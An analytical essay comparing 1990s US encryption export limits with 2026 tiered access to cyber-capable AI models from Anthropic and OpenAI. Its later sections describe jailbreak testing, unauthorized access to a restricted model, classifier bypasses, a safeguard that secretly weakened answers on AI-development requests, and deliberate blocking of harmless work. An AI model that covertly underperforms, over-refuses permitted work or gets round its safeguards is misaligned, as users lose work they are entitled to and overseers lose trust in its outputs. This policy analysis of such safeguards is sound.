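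Critics reply that this demand won't last. Chinese companies have put more effort into their own chips since 2022, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as slower than Nvidia's best but increasingly serviceable. *Whack-a-Chip* argues that hardware controls are futile, partly because Chinese laboratories are learning to get more out of the chips they can still buy. It recommends that Washington follow their published papers, code and models to track these gains. Companies have also complained about the cost of compliance. One told BIS that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that others would give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculation in 2023.

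The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that can do more with a poor chip can usually do more with a good one too. The argument about Chinese chipmakers is stronger. Tom's Hardware reports that some officials in Washington came to believe that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence while Blackwell chips stayed out of reach. Beijing has kept most of the H200s out, so it is still unclear whether selling them would have that effect.

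## Encryption: a weaker version for export

Nvidia slowed down its chips so that it could sell them in China. In the 1990s American software companies similarly weakened their encryption so that they could export it. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States kept strong encryption on the Munitions List alongside missiles, and generally let companies export only versions with keys of 40 bits, meaning 40 ones and zeros. By the end of 2000 it had dropped most of these limits.

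### The 40-bit limit

The export controls were meant to protect the US government's ability to eavesdrop. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), they were intended to delay the spread of strong encryption, and senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run anyway. Licensing also let the government examine each product in detail before foreigners could buy it.

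Until 1983 every export of an encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department. In 1992 the government agreed on an easier route with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. Mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used 40-bit keys and one of two approved ciphers. The software could not let users lengthen the key, which was an attempt to prevent conversion. There was also a limit of 512 bits on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key. (Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones, because attackers have better methods than trying every possibility.)

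The export rules were looser for some users. Banks could have encryption of any strength for money transactions, and the State Department generally licensed strong encryption to American companies for their foreign offices. Inside the United States, anyone could use any encryption. But most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains, so the administration tried to use export rules to influence what Americans bought as well.

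### How fast the keys fell

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Compared with a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 (2^88) times as many.

In 1997 RSA Data Security began offering prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Several contests used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. The results below come mainly from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* and a press release by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF 1999).

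| Solved | Key length | Time taken | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | About 250 |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | 13 days | Up to 5,000 at once |
| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | 96 days | Up to 14,000 in a day |
| October 1997 | 56 bits (RC5) | About 250 days | Tens of thousands |
| February 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | 39 days | Tens of thousands |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine |
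| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | 22 hours | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs |

The first winner was a Berkeley graduate student who borrowed idle university workstations. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, reported that the workstations tested 100 billion keys an hour, enough to try every 40-bit key in 11 hours. Finding a 56-bit key at that speed would have taken up to 82 years.

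Eighteen months later, EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in a little over nine days. It won in 56 hours partly because it happened to find the key after searching a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^20 years.

EFF built the machine to rebut claims by US officials that breaking one DES message would take months on computer networks costing millions of dollars. Cryptographers had been sceptical of DES since at least 1977, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one key a day. A rich government could perhaps have afforded that, but a criminal could not. Short keys therefore suited American intelligence only while code-breaking was expensive. The National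 Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, can break a 40-bit key, but so can a student with access to a computer lab.

### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

In June 1991 someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages, to the online discussion network Usenet. An American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, had written it. PGP was far stronger than the exportable products, and readers abroad could download it as easily as Americans could. The government classed PGP as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a felony (Weise, 1996, *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program*, Associated Press). Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993.

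Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a court would rule that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. But PGP was already in wide use, and a conviction would not have recalled the copies already distributed.

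### Bernstein and source code as speech

The constitutional question reached the courts through Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Bernstein sued after the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the program, his academic paper about it or his instructions in English.

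He won in the trial court and again, in May 1999, before a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote that the First Amendment protected source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because cryptographers use it the way mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing, which American courts rarely accept.

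The government argued that it was regulating what source code does, since code can control a computer without conveying any information to its user. Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until another program translates it, and that source code doesn't lose its protection as expression just because it is partly functional. She also objected to the procedure because officials had almost unlimited discretion, there was no deadline for applications referred to the President, and refused applicants could not go to court.

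The rules also let an author export source code printed in a book but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. EFF therefore published the designs for its code-breaking machine only on paper. Anyone abroad could scan or retype printed code, so the distinction did little for national security. But a rule that also covered books would have been harder to defend in court.

The appeals court's judges voted to rehear the case, and in September 1999 Chief Judge Hug withdrew the panel's opinion, less than five months after it was issued (Hug (1999), *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court (Brausch (2016), *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. A government lawyer told the trial judge that officials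 would not enforce several of them, and in 2003 she dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003)).

In April 2000, a different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling stands, but the judges added that national security can outweigh protected speech, according to Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment*. They left the lower court to apply this to the export rules. No court settled whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code.

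### Foreign products, online shops and the end of the limits

The commercial pressure was probably stronger than the legal pressure. A December 1997 survey found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones, so foreign companies were already selling encryption well above the 40-bit limit. Online shops and banks also needed to protect card numbers and account details from thieves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, industry argued that the rules handed sales to foreign competitors and left legitimate users abroad without strong American products.

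The Clinton administration first tried a compromise, moving commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key that the police can obtain. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. For most dual-use goods, Commerce had to consider whether buyers could get the same thing from foreign suppliers, but encryption was now exempt from that test. NOAA later based its satellite tiers on the same test.

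Key recovery would have kept messages safe from criminals while leaving them open to the government. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the government's role in deciding who could hold the spare keys. In 1998 the administration allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to nearly every country without key recovery, two months after EFF showed that such keys were weak. The administration also gave insurers, health organisations and, with some restrictions, online merchants the same favourable treatment as banks.

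The main change came in January 2000, when the United States began letting companies export encryption with keys of any length, after a technical review, to private buyers everywhere except seven countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. The government loosened the rules for published source code as well. In October it removed most of the remaining distinctions between government and private customers in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

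Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, but companies can now export most products under a standing licence exception, though some require a review or reports to the government. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Companies still need licences to sell some products, including certain high-capacity network equipment and code-breaking tools, to many foreign government customers, which BIS grades by sensitivity. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code openly have had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard.

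The limits may still have met their original aim of delay. Foreign buyers of mass-market American software had weak encryption for most of the 1990s, and the NSA presumably read some of their messages. Nobody outside the government can say how valuable those messages were, or how much users lost to other eavesdroppers.

### FREAK, Logjam and the cost in 2015

Early protocols for secure web connections included export-grade settings so that products could comply with American law. Many servers still accepted those settings long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker downgrade a modern connection to the old level of protection.

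| Group of secure web servers | Exposed to FREAK, 3 March 2015 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Servers of the million most popular sites | 9.6% | 8.5% |

These figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the internet daily. Green (2015) reports in *Attack of the week* that the affected sites included those of the White House and the NSA. Most of the trusted servers seemed to belong to content delivery networks, companies that host copies of other organisations' sites. A few companies could therefore fix many servers at once, which probably explains the sharp fall in the first row.

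*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most popular secure sites. Logjam and FREAK both involved keys limited to 512 bits, the same limit as in the 1992 agreement. Breaking a 512-bit RSA key, the type involved in FREAK, took 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer several months in 1999, but by 2015 it cost about $100.

The shares measure exposure and do not show that anyone stole data. An attack through FREAK also needed a vulnerable browser. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that 18% of 1.2 million visits to a test page came from vulnerable browsers, though people who visit such a page are not typical. It also describes DROWN, a third flaw of this kind, which put one in three secure web servers at risk in March 2016.

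Programming mistakes in browsers also contributed to FREAK, as did server operators who kept obsolete settings because they thought supporting old software was harmless. But Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules before engineers designed the protocol. The rules were meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but 15 years after the government relaxed them, they were still weakening Americans' connections to the US government.

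### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who oppose restrictions on AI models often cite this history. It applies most closely to downloadable models, which can spread as PGP did. But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so a shopper with a 40-bit browser was easier to rob. A customer whose AI model refuses to help break into a network usually loses nothing she needs for her own safety. The exception is security work, where attackers and defenders use the same skills to find flaws. A hospital that can't use the best model to test its own systems is more exposed to attack, much as the shopper was.

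AI also differs from encryption in cost. One programmer could write PGP, and a foreign company could build DES into a product from a published standard. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a large specialist staff, so fewer people can supply a substitute, at least until cheaper models catch up. The chip thresholds are meant to keep the number of suppliers small.

Encryption also has to run on the user's own computer. If a company encrypted everyone's messages on its own servers, it could read them, which would defeat the purpose for many users. Exporters therefore had to give customers a working copy of the software. An AI company can keep the model on its own servers and so control what customers receive. The content delivery networks had similar control in 2015 and removed the old settings within days.

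The legal comparison also has limits. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The Bernstein panel's reasoning relied on people reading source code to learn ideas, which nobody does with billions of weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models if it has proper procedural safeguards. Fletcher struck down the encryption export rules partly because they had no firm deadlines and no appeal to a court.

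## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, from almost all its customers because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only selected organisations that maintain or defend important software could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the company began selling a successor to the public. The public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, are the same model with different safeguards.

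### Project Glasswing

Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code and fix them before attackers found them. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 40 companies had access in April, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with the model's help. By June, members had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to Jacobs's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Attackers could use the same skill. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for a publicly known weakness in Windows.

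Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, describes a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the training company Mercor. The group had not used the model for attacks but still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

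These reports describe people using the model on someone else's system and do not mention anyone copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA leak. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He expected the risk to grow with each new member.

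Anthropic nevertheless expanded the programme in early June, from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that even 200 was too few to make much difference, because every organisation with software has flaws to fix. Lindner and Boehm were probably both right, so a members-only programme was hard to sustain.

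### How Fable 5 handles a risky request

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, at the same price. In its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic calls them "two configurations" of one model. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and everyone else got Fable 5. Both models were suspended from 12 June to the end of the month under a US government order, but Fable has otherwise been on sale since its launch.

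Classifiers check what users ask Fable 5 and what it produces. If they flag something, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback and argues that customers would rather have a weaker answer than a refusal. At launch the classifiers covered three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk and using them to train another model. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries this way. A distilled copy could have much of the original's skill and none of its safeguards, so one successful copier could give everyone something close to the restricted tier. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product.

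The system card described another safeguard. When someone asked for help developing advanced AI models, it would make Fable less effective without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. These requests now fall back to an Opus model, like those caught by the other safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. A researcher who isn't told that an answer has been weakened has no reason to switch to another model, and may draw the wrong conclusion from a failed experiment.

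Anthropic also began keeping all requests and answers from models of this class for 30 days, including those of business customers. It said it would use the data only for safety and log every time an employee looked at it. The purpose is to catch attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless alone. Some companies do not want a supplier to hold their data, so in September Anthropic announced a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers. That system was still in private testing in November. In the meantime, Anthropic has relaxed the safeguard for eligible customers, who can use Fable with no retention.

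### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier can err by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic reduces the first kind of error by accepting more of the second. It sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably but not clearly harmless, and calls this range of requests the "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

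Suppose that 1,000 requests each have a 2% chance of being harmful. Blocking all of them stops about 20 harmful requests and 980 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the 20 could lead to an attack on a hospital, but customers get worse answers to the 980 harmless requests.

The margin also limits what people can gain from a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks work only for one narrow kind of request. If one gets a user slightly past the classifier, the answer usually falls within the safety margin and is harmless. A universal jailbreak, the most serious kind, unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic says it probably cannot prevent these completely, so it tries to make them slow and costly enough to find that it can spot attempts before they succeed. It has also proposed a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

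A jailbreak is the main way to convert Fable into something like Mythos, and one person can publish a method for everyone to use. But Anthropic can update the classifiers on its own servers, whereas no one can update a gun design that people have already downloaded. After researchers reported a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that method more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

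### Four categories of cyber use

After it restored Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work that the classifiers should block and allow.

| Category | Examples | How Fable 5 should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
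| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, studying logs after an attack | Allow |

The first category covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some techniques in this category, such as evading antivirus software, but blocks them because they are common in real attacks.

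The second category is harder to police. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Suppose two people ask Fable for help getting into a hospital's network. The hospital has hired one of them, and the other wants to steal patient records. Their requests could be identical word for word, and the thief can claim to have a contract. The test is legitimate only if the system's owner has authorised it, and a classifier cannot establish that from the text. Anthropic therefore blocks both people from using Fable for this work, and the honest tester has to prove who she is through a separate process.

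The line between the second and third categories also depends on what other models can do. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models could not easily find it. NOAA applies a similar test to satellite images. As rival models improve, Anthropic can allow more flaw-finding without changing Fable.

### Separate access for biologists

At launch, Fable 5 sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. It had tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapies, which use viruses of this kind to carry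 treatments into cells, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

Good and bad purposes are also hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure collapse. A classifier that blocked all work on such toxins would have blocked that research.

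In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Most of the reduction was in everyday questions, such as what a blood test result means. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

In June, Anthropic promised to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic developed a separate programme for these professionals with the US government, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which had enrolled its first participants by September. Joining the cybersecurity programme does not remove the biology safeguards. Penetration testers don't need help with biological viruses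 for their work, and keeping the programmes separate limits the damage if someone steals or misuses one account.

### How well the safeguards worked

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is an average over all customers, most of whom probably never ask about hacking or viruses. If biologists made up 3% of sessions and the classifiers stopped all of those sessions, the overall figure could still be below 5%, but the model would be almost useless to biologists. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the range of blocked biology questions as sometimes "comically" broad.

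The safeguards also interfered with some ordinary office work. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out business tasks, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for breaking the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. These results mainly show that familiar methods fail. A criminal group or an intelligence service could spend far more than 1,000 hours and would have no reason to report what it found.

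Harder tests were less reassuring. In one, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple hacking task and could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but the company claimed that it resisted every attempt only on more complex and realistic tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing but did not finish one. Partial progress in so little time suggests that a longer attempt might succeed.

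The institute did not test the next version, 5.1, before its release in September. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that later testing can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch. The institute did test 5.2 before its release in November.

### Three tiers of verified access

In August Anthropic began giving defenders wider access to Mythos 5 through security companies and its own products. It also set aside $35 million in usage credits for developers of open-source software, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of American organisations.

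The larger change came in October, when Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program and divided the programme into three tiers. The programme already gave security professionals looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
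| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Proof of professional standing or an established security programme | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
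| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

In April only a few dozen organisations could use a Mythos model. Now a freelance researcher with a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access with a passport and possibly a selfie, and may get an answer in two days. Defense Access keeps more safeguards than the higher tiers, so she still cannot use Mythos to write exploits for a client's penetration test.

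Requirements for Red Team Access vary with the applicant. A penetration-testing firm needs only one item from a short list, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These are reasonable signs of a real business, though a patient criminal group could acquire some of them. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic cannot directly check every approval, so it depends partly on the tester's word.

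Other conditions are meant to stop access from spreading. Organisations must attest that they use multi-factor login and frequently replace the keys that their software uses to connect. The upper two tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it complies. A member that wants to do security work for clients needs separate approval. The clients may not query the model themselves, and may see only finished results that the member's staff have reviewed. Re-export rules for chips have a similar aim, but Anthropic can enforce its conditions by closing an account.

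Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The published list is not exhaustive. It is much shorter than July's list of prohibited uses, and it omits writing malware and avoiding detection, probably because professional testers need to imitate real attackers.

Anthropic may also turn down a well-qualified applicant. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. American machine gun law, by contrast, favours the police and the armed forces.

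Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier and do not need new approval for current models. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Fewer restrictions in versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic loosened the restrictions on the public version over the same months. From September, Fable 5.1 could search for software flaws but still could not write exploits for them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the classifiers had improved and partly because Anthropic now permitted work it had previously blocked.

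Fable 5.1 still passes a request to a weaker model if it involves searching for flaws in a program's compiled form, the machine-readable version that customers normally receive. Anthropic does not explain why it treats compiled code differently from source code, but this may be a rough test of whether the user is authorised to look for flaws, since a company usually has the source code of its own products and an outsider often has only the compiled program. The test does not work for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

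Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, including 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Combining the two cybersecurity figures suggests that Fable now blocks about a sixth as many such requests as it did before September (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), but this is only a rough estimate because the figures cover different sets of products. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1.

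Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can now use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme if they run it through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they fix them. The product limits what they can do with the model, so Anthropic has less need to examine each user.

The restricted skills are also no longer confined to Mythos. Anthropic tests how many of 1,829 published flaws a model can find again. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of September, found 78.3%, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends for most everyday work, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, more than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore has to put safeguards on its everyday models too, and verify the people who want them lifted.

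With 5.2, Anthropic also tried limiting the model itself. During training, it kept some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models, at roughly the level of Opus 5.5. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, this limit applies to both, and Anthropic cannot lift it for a trusted customer by switching off a classifier.

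## OpenAI's tiers for verified security professionals

Anthropic sells one model with two sets of safeguards. OpenAI also loosens safeguards for verified security professionals, but it trains separate models for the riskiest work. It started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. In August it reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

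### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched the programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, because the classifiers meant to detect hacking also hindered honest developers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which either a defender or an attacker might send. Under the pilot, people who verified their identity faced fewer restrictions. Stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission remained prohibited for everyone.

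In April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that objective criteria such as identity checks should determine access in most cases. But it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new and more permissive model that could look for flaws in compiled software, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

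By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates them with two requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and instead offered a scanner to detect the flaw, while GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused this even with Trusted Access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool to do it and tried the tool on a test server.

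Few people had access to the most permissive models at first. In June, about 30 partners had the updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to CyberMaterial. By November, OpenAI counted thousands of security professionals across all of Daybreak.

### Who qualifies for Blue and Red

The table shows the tiers in late November 2026. Most of it comes from OpenAI's help page for Daybreak.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
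|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer | Adults, companies and governments that OpenAI approves | Businesses that OpenAI approves |
| Typical work | Secure coding, reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests, research into new flaws |
| Models that refuse less | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Also GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
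| GPT-6 Cyber | No | No | Only with separate approval |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI then weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Assessing the last factor requires judgement, which fits poorly with the preference for objective criteria expressed in April. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red access as an exception.

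After OpenAI approves a company, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular employees or projects, and it must also be on for each request. The standard safeguards apply to all the company's other traffic. Customers may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own clients, and they may test other people's systems only with explicit permission.

Login rules have become stricter as the models have improved. Since September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that a thief cannot copy by tricking someone into typing a password. Red organisations must use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor login, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts software requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, so a criminal who stole an access key could not use it from any other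 address.

OpenAI keeps monitoring customers after it approves them. Its developer guide, *Cybersecurity checks*, says that too much suspicious activity can lead to a temporary suspension. If the customer labels requests by user, OpenAI can suspend one person after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation.

OpenAI blocks some requests in every tier, but it has changed which ones. In May it said it still blocked approved users of GPT-5.5 from stealing credentials, hiding from detection and deploying malware, among other things. In August it published an example in which GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted a request to write a tool that reads a browser's protected cookies on a Mac. Cookies can give whoever has them access to the user's accounts, so the tool would be useful to thieves as well as penetration testers.

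OpenAI also places accounts it flags as high risk on a level below the standard one. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of security questions from these accounts, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### What identity adds to a classifier

An example with invented numbers shows why a company would check identities. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier flags 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and the company blocks every flagged request.

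The classifier catches 990 malicious requests and misses 10. It also blocks 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 5%. Although the classifier is accurate, 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because malicious requests are rare.

Now suppose the company verifies some users and lets all their requests through. These users send 80% of the harmless requests and 2% of the malicious ones.

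| | Classifier alone | Classifier for unverified users only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | About 30 |

The classifier now screens only 199,800 harmless requests and blocks 5% of them, or 9,990. Verified users send 20 malicious requests, which all pass, and the classifier misses about 10 of the other 980. The company avoids nearly 40,000 wrongful blocks and lets through about 20 more malicious requests, or about 2,000 fewer wrongful blocks for each additional malicious request.

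Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage those 20 requests can do. If attackers stole or rented enough accounts to send 10% of malicious requests through verified users, rather than 2%, about 109 would get through, up from 30. Hardware keys and registered networks are meant to keep that share low.

The example assumes weaker controls than Daybreak has, because Daybreak's verified users still face some safeguards and can lose their access. But it leaves out the extra help an attacker would get from Red, whose models are more willing to assist and sometimes more skilled.

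### Why OpenAI trains separate models

OpenAI can switch off its classifiers for a particular account, but the refusals it has trained into a model stay in place. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives OpenAI's August measurements of how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
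|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

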